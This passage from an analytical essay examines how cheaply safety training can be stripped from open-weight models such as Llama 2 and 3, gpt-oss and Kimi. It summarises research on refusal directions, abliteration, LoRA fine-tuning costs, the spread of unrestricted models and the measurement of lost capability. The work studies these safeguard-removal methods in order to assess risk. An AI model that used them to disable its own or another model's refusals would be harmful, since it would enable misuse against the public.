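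Llama 2-Chat without its refusal direction attempted far fewer harmful requests when it was given Meta's default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text and here includes explicit safety guidelines. The researchers tested this on 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model is judged to attempt. The prompt lowered the rate from 62.9% to 4.4% for the 70-billion-weight version and from 79.9% to 22.6% for the 7-billion-weight version. The system prompt hardly affected the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and Arditi and colleagues doubt that its wording alone accounts for the difference.

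The system prompt offers Meta no protection, because anyone who holds the weights can leave it out. But its instruction restored much of Llama 2's safe behaviour after the direction was removed, which should not have happened if refusal depended entirely on that one direction. The model seems to have some other way of arriving at a safe answer.

### A few per cent of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the stored weights that produce refusals in the two smaller Llama 2-Chat models. They expected some overlap with the weights behind general ability, since a model has to understand a request before it can decline it, and they found a large one. When they deleted the weights that mattered most for safe answers, the smaller of the two models lost its safety altogether, but its average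 score on six general tests also dropped from 0.58 to about 0.35.

They therefore looked for weights that mattered for safe answers but not much for ordinary tasks, and found that these made up only about 3% of the total. Deleting them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90% and kept the average test score above 0.5, so the model lost some ability but stayed usable. They then repeated the analysis on ranks, the simple components that add up to a full weight matrix, and found that about 2.5% of these were specific to safety. In one version of that experiment, the model attempted 71% of plain harmful requests and more than 90% under two kinds of jailbreak, while its test score was still 0.58.

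Like the experiment on the refusal direction, this one only removes something from the model, which gives a second reason to think the model could already produce harmful answers. It also suggests an obvious defence, which is to keep those weights fixed during later fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-weight model, fine-tuning it on small numbers of harmless examples from Alpaca. After 50 examples, the attack success rate was 91% with either none or nearly half of the weights frozen, and 85% with two-thirds frozen. Freezing made a clear difference only with 10 examples, where it cut the rate from 53% to 23%.

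Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning opens new pathways around the original safety mechanism. If they are right, the sparse weights show that refusal depends on a small part of the model, but they do not show what fine-tuning changes. The researchers tested only Llama 2-Chat, because few other open models had such thorough safety training, and they caution that models trained in other ways might behave differently.

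The measured damage from harmless data also depends on how it is measured. After training a model on 100 Alpaca examples, Wei and colleagues report an attack success rate of 94%, counting any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on the whole dataset and report a rate of only 16.1%, but they counted only answers that GPT-4 gave its highest harmfulness rating. The two groups also used different requests and very different amounts of training. Both found that harmless data weakens refusals, but neither percentage should be taken as the size of the effect.

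### The first words of a reply

Another explanation is that safety training concentrates its effect on the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) reports this pattern after comparing the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and of Gemma, Google's open-weight family.

This matters because each token depends on the ones before it, which makes the probability of a whole reply a product:

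P(reply) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a base model begins its reply to a harmful request with a compliant phrase half the time, and safety training cuts this to one time in a thousand without changing how the model continues after that phrase. The full harmful reply is now 500 times less likely. To undo this, further training only has to make the compliant opening likely again, and a handful of examples can do that. This also explains why some jailbreaks work by supplying the opening words.

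Safety training can produce deeper refusals than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a common form of safety training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with a version that introduces the material in stages. It measured how strongly each version suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies at each position. Across three models, suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens averaged 3.3 after the common training and 9.0 after the staged training. The staged models also better resisted attacks that supply the opening words of the reply.

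Even an ordinary model that is well into a harmful answer keeps some internal record that the content is harmful, but does not act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the activations at that point. These activations distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the distinction became clearer the further the reply had gone. The activations at the ordinary tokens of the reply gave a much weaker signal.

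### What the accounts share, and what later work corrected

One account concerns activations, one stored weights and one output, so they are compatible and may describe a single process. A small set of weights could produce the refusal component of the activations, and that component could make the reply more likely to begin with an apology. This is conjecture, but in all three accounts safety training leaves most of the model unchanged.

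More recent work has mainly revised the claim that there is only one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. These families form cones in several dimensions, and some of the directions in them reflect separate mechanisms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories by the model's reason for declining and computed a direction for each. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to those for vague requests or missing abilities. But pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of all kinds, including refusals of harmless requests. Removing a direction left several other components of refusal in place. The researchers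 then broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core shared by all the categories, along with features specific to each category that shaped the style of the refusal.

A shared core would explain why Arditi and colleagues got such strong results from a single direction, and the remaining components might explain why Llama 2's system prompt still worked after they removed that direction. Given the correction, "one direction" is a useful approximation. The correction doesn't support the idea that refusal is spread too widely through a model to be removed.

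*Minionese* also describes a second correction, from Zhao and colleagues in 2025, who found that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate mechanisms with separate directions. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still indicate that the request is harmful. Wei and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this in Llama 2-Chat, where more than half of the attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another, carried enough information to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the most accurate heads was less effective at ending refusals than deleting the sparse weights. Safety training seems to have attached a fairly small response to a distinction that the model already represents in many places.

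### Training that would make the premise false

The premise applies to a kind of training, not to language models in general. As Touvron and colleagues describe them, all three of Meta's safety steps train the model on its replies. They reward safe answers but cannot detect whether the model still has the knowledge behind unsafe ones, so a model can satisfy them completely by learning when to decline.

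A developer can also try to remove the ability itself, either by leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training text so that the model never learns it, or by training a finished model until it no longer holds certain knowledge. If either method succeeded completely, an attacker would have nothing to uncover, and the premise would be false for that model and subject. Yang and colleagues recommended filtering the pre-training text. Qi and colleagues expected filtering to reduce the scope and severity of harmful behaviour but not to prevent it, since a model may still generalise from the text that remains.

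How well either approach can work depends on the ability. Instructions for making a particular pathogen rely on specific facts, which a developer could in principle withhold. Writing a fraudulent letter takes the same skill as writing an honest one, so a developer cannot remove that skill and still sell a useful writing assistant. However the developer trains the model, the premise is therefore likely to hold for deception, harassment and disinformation, which Gade and colleagues expected to be the main misuses of Llama 2.

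Other proposals would leave the harmful abilities in the model but make them harder to reach. One is to suppress unsafe text more deeply, as the staged training does. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers integrate the safety-critical weights with those the model needs for everything else, so that removing the refusals would ruin the model. Lermen and colleagues mention a more modest goal, a guarantee that a model withstands LoRA fine-tuning up to a certain rank. The safety of such a model would still depend on how much effort an attacker was willing to put in.

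## What it costs to remove safety training

If refusals depend on a small part of a model, removing them should not take much work. The second premise of the BadLlama argument is that anyone who has the weights can undo the safety training cheaply. The first person to do this for a given model has to pay for computing time, obtain training data and know the procedure. Everyone after that can use the first person's copy. The BadLlama papers give the cost of the computing and, in one case, the data.

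### Two hundred dollars against half a million

Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 removing the refusals of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. They estimated that pre-training the model cost $552,960 at $1.50 per GPU-hour, at least 2,765 times as much as removing its refusals. Lermen and colleagues also spent less than $200 on the 70-billion-weight model. Its pre-training took 1.7 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $2.6 million at the same rate, or about 13,000 times as much.

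Fine-tuning for any purpose costs far less than pre-training, so a ratio of this size does not show that Meta's safety training was unusually weak. The Stanford team behind Alpaca, for example, taught the 7-billion-weight LLaMA to follow instructions in 24 GPU-hours. The ratio is more useful as a measure of how much a release gives away. Someone who could never have paid for the pre-training gets its results for free and pays only for the fine-tuning.

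The two $200 budgets also cover different expenses. Lermen and colleagues included generating their training data and renting one GPU, while Gade and colleagues counted only GPU-hours.

### Badllama 3

In 2024 Volkov repeated the experiment on Llama 3. The work began as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment. In his course entry, he described it as an improvement "from tens of GPU-hours and $200 to 30min and $0".

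With quantized LoRA, by then the standard method, Volkov removed the refusals of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in 5 minutes on one data-centre GPU, for less than $0.50. The 70-billion-weight version took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. Both kept most of their scores on standard tests. He also tried two newer methods. One adjusts the model's activations instead of its weights, and trains between a tenth and a thirtieth as many parameters as LoRA. The other deletes the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found, which requires no training. The newer methods cut the times to 1 minute for the small model and 30 minutes for the large one. These figures give a fivefold saving for the small model and a one-and-a-half-fold saving for the large one, though Volkov describes the saving as three- to fivefold.

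These figures cover only GPU time. Volkov trained on datasets from the two earlier BadLlama projects, so he had no data to pay for. He tested the deletion of the refusal direction using weights that Arditi and colleagues had already altered, and estimated the running time separately.

The $0 in his summary refers to the smaller model, which he also altered in 30 minutes on a GPU that a cloud service lends to users for free. The service paid for the computing, so price no longer kept anyone with an internet connection from trying.

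### From hundreds of hours to minutes

Volkov presents his results as the latest stage of a steep fall, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2023 figure rests on private communication about the first BadLlama. The 2022 figure is an extrapolation. Volkov took the 24 GPU-hours that Alpaca had needed and scaled them up to the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion weights:

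65/7 × 24 ≈ 223 GPU-hours

Alpaca's training taught a base model to follow instructions and did not remove any refusals, so the starting point is an estimate for a different task. The 2022 date is also wrong, because Alpaca was built on LLaMA, which Meta did not release until February 2023. With the date corrected, the fall looks faster, taking less than a year and a half.

Volkov also matched models by their score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, rather than by size. The 65-billion-weight LLaMA and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 both score about 68%, so he compared 223 hours for the first with 5 minutes for the second, a factor of almost 2,700. If training time grows in proportion to size, as Volkov assumed in his extrapolation, the difference in size accounts for a factor of about 8 (65 ÷ 8). Between the 65-billion-weight LLaMA and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, which are close in size,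 the time falls from 223 hours to 45 minutes, a factor of about 300.

That is still a very large drop, and better methods probably explain much of it. Besides LoRA and quantization, they include faster software for one part of the calculation, which Volkov credits with an eightfold saving. Differences in the amount of training data may also have contributed. Matching models by score makes sense for estimating the cost of unlocking a given level of ability, but it exaggerates how much easier removal itself has become.

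Volkov expected the cost to fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025. A proper check would need the same models on the same hardware. The closest available comparison is a Financial Times test from May 2026, reported in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Financial Times staff removed the refusals of Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware. This is at least three times as fast as Volkov's 30 minutes for the larger Llama 3, which fits his forecast, but the report does not give the size of the model or describe the computer. The forecast had little practical importance by then, because anyone who could afford $0.25 could already afford $2.50.

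### Data and skill

Removing safety training now takes little training data too. According to Volkov, the first BadLlama dataset had about 18,000 question-answer pairs, and the second about 5,000. Yang and colleagues succeeded with 100 examples, and Qi and colleagues with ten. Deleting the refusal direction requires no example answers.

Skill remained an obstacle for longer. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) traced how people make and share unrestricted models on Hugging Face. They report that until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of its internals. Then a free program reduced the procedure to a single command.

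The program visibly increased the number of unrestricted models being published. Garcia and colleagues at the company 10a Labs identified 3,471 original unrestricted models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. People published about 89 a month before the program came out and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. But the program was used for only a little over half of the new models, and the remaining 150 or so a month is still well above the earlier 89. Some of these may also have been made with it, because about a fifth of all the originals have no information about the method. Even so, interest in unrestricted models was probably growing for other reasons too.

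Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in a story by the US broadcaster NPR that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior employee at a leading laboratory, and that now anyone with a $400 laptop could do it (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News, 2026). Schwartz's company sells safety testing, and he overstates how hard it used to be, since Gade was a junior researcher on a fellowship when he made BadLlama. But Gade had experienced mentors and access to a research cluster, and users of the new program need neither.

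### The price of a copy

Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to remove the safety training themselves, because they can download an adapter that someone else has made. Volkov notes that an adapter for stripping Llama 3's refusals is less than 100 megabytes, under a thousandth of the size of the 70-billion-weight model. Attaching one requires no training data and no understanding of the method.

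In practice, people mostly share whole models, and deleting an original has little effect once others have repackaged it. Garcia and colleagues counted 8,164 compressed copies of unrestricted models, an average of 2.4 for each original, in formats that suit home computers. Three accounts made 52% of them. One of those accounts has since vanished from Hugging Face along with the 936 copies it published, but other people's copies of the same models are still in circulation.

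The same researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications that use unrestricted models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before the one-command removal program, while a popular tool for installing models was maturing. That tool also needs only one command, and 43% of the applications mention it in their documentation. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the difficulty of installing unrestricted models held developers back more than a shortage of them did.

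Some companies offer services that don't require users to have a suitable computer. In September 2026, SC Media reported on a firm that sells browser access to altered versions of open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Another firm, which Garcia and colleagues examined, charges $0.20 per million tokens of input, enough text for several novels.

### How soon, how many and for what

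Unrestricted versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon were already public when Gade and colleagues wrote their paper. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, Volkov counted 20 days between Meta's release and a high-quality unrestricted version. The gap has since become much shorter for at least some models. The developer of the one-command program, who has an interest in making it look good, told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The altered GLM-5.3 took longer but was on sale within about a month of the original's release, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒.

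NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by methods that delete refusal directions, up from about 600 in 2024. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted unrestricted models of all kinds in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and found 11,598. They examined 17,104 models and traced the links between them, assuming that a model built from an unrestricted one, or trained on data without refusals, is probably unrestricted too. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were unrestricted.

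Garcia and colleagues aimed to count only models that someone had deliberately altered, along with copies of them, but their total includes base models that never had any safety training. One of these is Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model in the set with more than 19 million downloads, so its popularity is not evidence that people are removing safeguards. The team used a language model to sort the models, did not check its decisions by hand, and covered only one hosting site. The true number of altered models could be well above or below their figure, though it is clearly in the thousands.

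Much less is known about use, because people run these models on their own computers. The developer of the removal program claims 13 million downloads for models made with it, but one person or automated system can download the same file many times. Applications built with the models give a better indication of purpose. Of the 1,643 that Garcia and colleagues found on GitHub, 37% were general chatbots and 16% were cybersecurity tools. The researchers classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Few are popular. Together they had about 11,600 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or seven each on average.

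Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on unrestricted models. One reportedly had 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. The main uses on these forums were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Some criminals have evidently adopted unrestricted models, but we can't tell from these counts how many.

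### Models with a hundred billion weights or more

Most models that people alter are small. In Garcia and colleagues' data, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or gaming computer. The most capable open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 are tens or hundreds of times larger, so the low prices for Llama 3 may not apply to them.

Published costs for large models are higher but still modest. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) puts the cost of weakening the refusals of gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2025, at about $5 for data and $4 for training.

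The highest price comes from an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose predecessor, Kimi K2, has about a trillion weights. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, the evaluators showed in April 2026 that an expert could reduce the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about 10 hours of work. The expert's time could easily cost more than the computing.

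| Model | Reported cost | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | under $200 | GPU time | Gade and colleagues |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | under $200 | GPU time and data | Lermen and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | under $0.50 | GPU time | Volkov |
| Llama 3 70B | under $2.50 | GPU time | Volkov |
| gpt-oss-120b | about $9 | training and data | *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* |
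| Kimi K2.5 | under $500 | computing, plus about 10 hours of expert work | Nexairi Mentis |

These prices do not form a clear trend, because they cover different expenses and the researchers removed refusals to different degrees. They still allow a rough update of the comparison with pre-training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for gpt-oss. At BadLlama's price of $1.50 an hour, that comes to $3.15 million, or 350,000 times the $9 removal cost. The paper gives no cost for Kimi K2, but it lists $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, another very large model. If Kimi K2.5 cost about as much, its pre-training was at least 11,000 times as expensive as the removal, which is close to the ratio for the largest Llama 2.

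Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was larger still. Its 2.8 trillion weights were released in July 2026 and take up about 1.4 terabytes even in a compressed format, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Holding them in memory takes at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, those GPUs would rent for $27 an hour, or $270 for ten hours. The actual cost would be higher, because training needs extra memory and few people know how to make that many GPUs work together. Even so, money alone would probably not stop a determined individual.

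Whether the method would work is less certain. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, reports that others have removed refusals from the trillion-weight Kimi K2, but that doing so gets harder as models grow and can damage their performance. When it was published, nobody had publicly shown whether the same could be done to Kimi K3. The commentary nevertheless describes size as "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", since anyone with enough hardware can alter a large model and rent out access to it, as the firm selling GLM-5.3 already does.

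An individual with the right skills and a few hundred dollars can still remove safety training from models of up to about a trillion weights. Most people cannot run models that large at home, and the largest models continue to grow. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that Moonshot planned to publish a version of K3 with about 3 trillion weights on 4 November. But the size needed for a given level of ability has been shrinking. Volkov points out that Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, matched the MMLU score of the 65-billion-weight LLaMA.

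## What refusal rates show and what they leave out

The third premise of the BadLlama argument is that the model still works after its safety training is removed. Cheap removal matters only if this is true. The main results of the 2023 papers were refusal rates, which don't establish it, because a model can stop refusing and still give useless answers.

### From refusal to harm

A model refuses when it declines a request. It attempts the request when it produces a recognisable try at the task, however bad. An answer is useful if it is correct and complete enough to act on. It enables harm if it lets someone do damage they could not have done as easily, or at all, without it.

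The table applies the first three terms to some hypothetical models. The last column gives the result from a program that searches answers for refusal phrases, the method both BadLlama papers used to score AdvBench.

| Hypothetical model | Refuses | Attempts | Useful answer | Phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes strings of random words | No | No | No | Complied |
| Never refuses but lacks the knowledge, and invents a wrong answer | No | Yes | No | Complied |
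| Deflects by answering a more innocent question | No | No | No | Complied |
| Apologises, then answers in full | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

For finding usable answers, the phrase search misclassifies all four models, while a classifier that detects attempts to answer misclassifies only the model that invents its answers. That error is the hardest to catch, because a fluent wrong answer looks right to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

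Whether a useful answer enables harm also depends on what other resources the person has. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports a small check in which one author spent ten minutes searching Google for 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests. The author could fulfil half of them, but none of 20 other requests that came with specific background material, such as a profile of the person to deceive. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a model could answer every request in AdvBench and often give the user nothing they couldn't find with a search engine.

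### Phrase searches, human raters and classifiers

HarmBench is the benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues built to replace the many incompatible tests then in use. It has 510 harmful requests, 400 in text and 110 with images. The text requests include 200 ordinary ones, 100 with background material and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. The main score is the attack success rate:

ASR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

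Here N is the number of answers, and each c is 1 if a classifier judges that answer to be an attempt and 0 if not. Malicious code with errors still counts as an attempt. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard so that a model's lack of skill would not make its safety training look effective.

That is a sensible way to compare defences, but a high attack success rate is not evidence for the third premise. A model that gave only wrong answers could score 100%. Volkov warns that a model with a high rate "may output gibberish". HarmBench's written criteria require an unambiguous instance of the behaviour, which excludes obvious gibberish but not confident wrong answers.

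To compare scoring methods, the HarmBench team had people label about 600 answers, roughly half of which were successes. AdvBench's phrase search agreed with the human labels 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. GPT-4, with instructions from an earlier paper, agreed 88% of the time, and HarmBench's own classifier agreed 93% of the time. The team made that classifier by training Llama 2-Chat 13B, the same model that Gade and colleagues had altered, to imitate GPT-4's verdicts.

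The results of phrase searches also depend on how much of an answer the program reads. Changing the number of tokens a model may write changed the attack success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens.

Human raters avoid these problems when judging whether a model tried to answer, but they are much less reliable at judging whether the answer would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that judging a bomb design takes expertise, and that a rater also needs to know how well the model would have done without any safety training. The single evaluator who rated BadLlama's answers as moderately to very helpful could judge whether they were on topic and detailed, but that isn't enough to establish whether answers to specialised requests were correct.

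Removing refusals makes automatic scoring even harder. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this on open-weight models. "Abliteration" is a common name for removing refusals by editing the weights directly, without fine-tuning. Young made 42 altered versions of ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights and gave each version 972 harmful requests. Young then compared a phrase search of the first 100 tokens with an automatic judge that evaluated the whole answer. The two methods gave almost the same refusal rate when averaged over all the models, but they differed by an average of 7 percentage points on individual models, and neither was consistently higher.

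When the phrase search covered the full answers, its agreement with the judge was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for the larger altered ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Many of the extra "refusals" came from phrases late in an answer, where a model may be adding a caution to something it has already supplied. Nobody checked the judge against human labels on these models, so it is unclear which method is right when they disagree.

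Young's data also show that an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. HarmBench's classifier rated as harmful 75% of the larger altered models' answers that the judge did not count as refusals. About two-thirds of all the non-refusals reached the 512-token limit, so a rater could not have known whether they would have become complete answers.

Chance in the editing process also affects the refusal rate. When Young repeated ten of his edits with a different random starting point, the rate changed by a median of 9 points and in one case by 25. A small difference between two altered models may therefore be due to chance if each model comes from a single run. This variation is too small to explain the 2023 results, in which Llama 2-Chat and its altered versions differed by more than 90 points.

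### Badllama 3 on HarmBench

Volkov used HarmBench to test the Llama 3 models whose refusals he had removed. The table gives the attack success rate before and after quantized LoRA fine-tuning. Readers can calculate the number of requests in each category from his percentages.

| Category | Requests | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 56 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 7.1% | 96.4% |
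| Cybercrime | 67 | 17.9% | 86.6% | 38.8% | 100% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 23.1% | 96.9% | 40.0% | 93.8% |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1% | 95.4% | 6.2% | 96.9% |
| Harassment | 25 | 0% | 96.0% | 8.0% | 100% |
| General harm | 22 | 13.6% | 86.4% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Copyright | 100 | 27.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% |

Excluding copyright requests, the 70-billion-parameter model attempted 64 of 300 requests before fine-tuning and 290 afterwards. For requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the number rose from 4 of 56 to 54. The increase was smaller for cybercrime and misinformation, where the original model had already attempted about two in five requests.

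Volkov's table covers 300 requests, but HarmBench has only 200 ordinary text requests. The table very probably also includes the 100 requests that come with background material, although Volkov wrote that he had put off testing those. If it does, his result is somewhat stronger than he claimed, because those are the requests a search engine is least able to fulfil.

The copyright results differ because HarmBench scores that category differently. An attempt to reproduce a song's lyrics is hard to distinguish from an original song in the same style, so Mazeika and colleagues require the real text. Their program splits the answer into overlapping pieces and checks whether these closely match pieces of the original, so a model can pass only if it has memorised the words.

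On this stricter test the larger model scored 33% before fine-tuning and 32% after. Removing refusals can't supply words that a model never memorised. These 100 requests are the only part of the benchmark that checks whether an answer is correct, and the only part where removing refusals brought no large gain. This shows how much the scoring standard affects the result, but it doesn't mean the other answers were wrong, since reciting a text exactly is an unusual skill.

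Volkov's second method, which adjusts a model's activations, produced an even sharper contrast. The larger model still attempted between 77% and 96% of the requests in every other category, but its copyright score fell from 33% to 1%, and the smaller model's fell from 27% to 2%. The method either damaged exact recall or taught the models to answer in a way that no longer reproduced the text. The attack success rates in the other categories do not show this change.

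### Mathematics, and how much of the drop is noise

Volkov tested general ability on six standard benchmarks and described the losses as minimal. After LoRA fine-tuning, the larger model's scores on five of them changed by no more than about 2 points. On the sixth, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems called GSM8K, the larger model's score fell from 91.6% to 87.0% and the smaller model's from 76.0% to 67.6%.

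To save time, he used small subsets that approximate the full benchmarks, so chance could account for part of this. The standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by luck, depends on the share of correct answers p and the number of questions n:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Suppose a subset has 100 questions. A model that gets 76% right then has a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 100), or about 4.3 points. For the difference between two such scores, the errors combine to about 6.3 points for the smaller model and 4.4 for the larger. The observed drops of 8.3 and 4.6 points are only slightly bigger than that, and one would want about twice the standard error before ruling out luck. (This overstates the noise somewhat, because both versions of a model answered the same questions.)

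In the same set of scores, the smaller model improved by 4.5 points on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about language. Removing refusals is unlikely to improve that skill, so swings of this size probably happen by chance. However, Volkov altered each model in three ways, and five of the six resulting models did worse at mathematics. The exception, the larger model without its refusal direction, improved by less than a point.

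*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) used larger samples to measure how several ways of deleting the refusal direction affect scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The change ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the method, with standard errors of about 1.3 points. The largest loss is far outside the noise, but two of the simpler methods lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average over three models. Removing refusals can therefore damage mathematical ability but doesn't have to. Young suggests that mathematics suffers most because each step depends on the ones before it, so one error makes the final answer wrong.

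### Knowledge multiplied by compliance

A score that combined willingness with knowledge would deal with some of the hypothetical models in the first table. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, propose one. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and they define a model's effective dangerous capabilities as its capacity to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. A direct test would need a list of dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. They therefore estimate the quantity as a product:

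effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but require knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. To keep refusals from affecting this score, the researchers count whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have refused. Compliance is the share of questions in a separate, openly harmful set that the model answers, as judged by another language model.

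Suppose a model answers 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its score is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% without changing accuracy, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The safety gap is the difference, 0.63.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, with and without their safeguards. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from around 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with less than 5% of the harmful questions, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. If compliance reached 95% at every size, multiplying it by accuracy would give the altered models a score of 0.52 at the smallest size and 0.81 at the largest. The score stayed below 0.05 for nearly all the original models. Alibaba's Qwen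 2.5 models, with up to 72 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

The gap grows mainly because larger models know more. Tests of the original models alone would miss this growth, because refusals keep those models' scores low at every size. The result is good evidence for the third premise as it applies to knowledge. It comes from two model families with conventional safety training, and the researchers do not claim that it holds for others.

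The product has several weaknesses as a measure of danger. With four options per question, a model that always complies but guesses at random would score about 0.25 instead of zero. Corrected for guessing, the share of questions the models answer correctly rises from about 40% to 80%, more steeply than raw accuracy does. The product also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score is too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous ones.

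It is also unclear how closely the questions used to measure accuracy match those used to measure compliance. According to the paper, a language model wrote the harmful questions from a list of topics. According to FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the researchers rephrased multiple-choice questions from the benchmark as open-ended ones. If the summary is right, accuracy and compliance concern much the same facts, and multiplying them makes more sense.

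Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's ability to write answers. Dombrowski and colleagues had a language model rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Models with their refusal direction removed did about as well as the originals. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 points lower, even though they had kept their multiple-choice accuracy, and the losses were smaller in larger models. This weakens the 2023 evidence from Lermen and colleagues, who relied on MMLU and HellaSwag to test their 70-billion-parameter model. Both tests are multiple-choice.

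### Measuring the loss directly

Nikolić and colleagues found a way to check the correctness of answers that a model has refused to give. They took harmless questions with known answers, on biology and mathematics, and made models refuse them. One method was fine-tuning, after which the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 refused 95.5% of the mathematics problems. They then broke through the refusals and counted right answers. The result is the jailbreak tax, the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

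jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses after a jailbreak. If a model originally solved 90% of the problems and solves 60% of those it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9, or one third. Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among attacks that were about equally good at ending refusals. The attacks with the highest tax substantially rewrote the question.

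Most of these attacks are prompts, so they are weak evidence about altered weights. Someone who has removed a model's refusals can ask the question plainly, which would explain why studies of altered weights usually find much smaller losses in capability. According to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), deleting the refusal direction from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 cut its refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while its MMLU score fell from 68.5 to 68.0. In Young's 2026 study, the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points across the 42 altered models.

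Young also tested eight altered models that other people had published. Four of them refused less than the best version he had made from the same original, and the average scores of those four changed by no more than 1 point. Thorough removal therefore doesn't require much damage, but a variant of one method that Young tried as a check lowered one model's score by 21 points and another's by 8.

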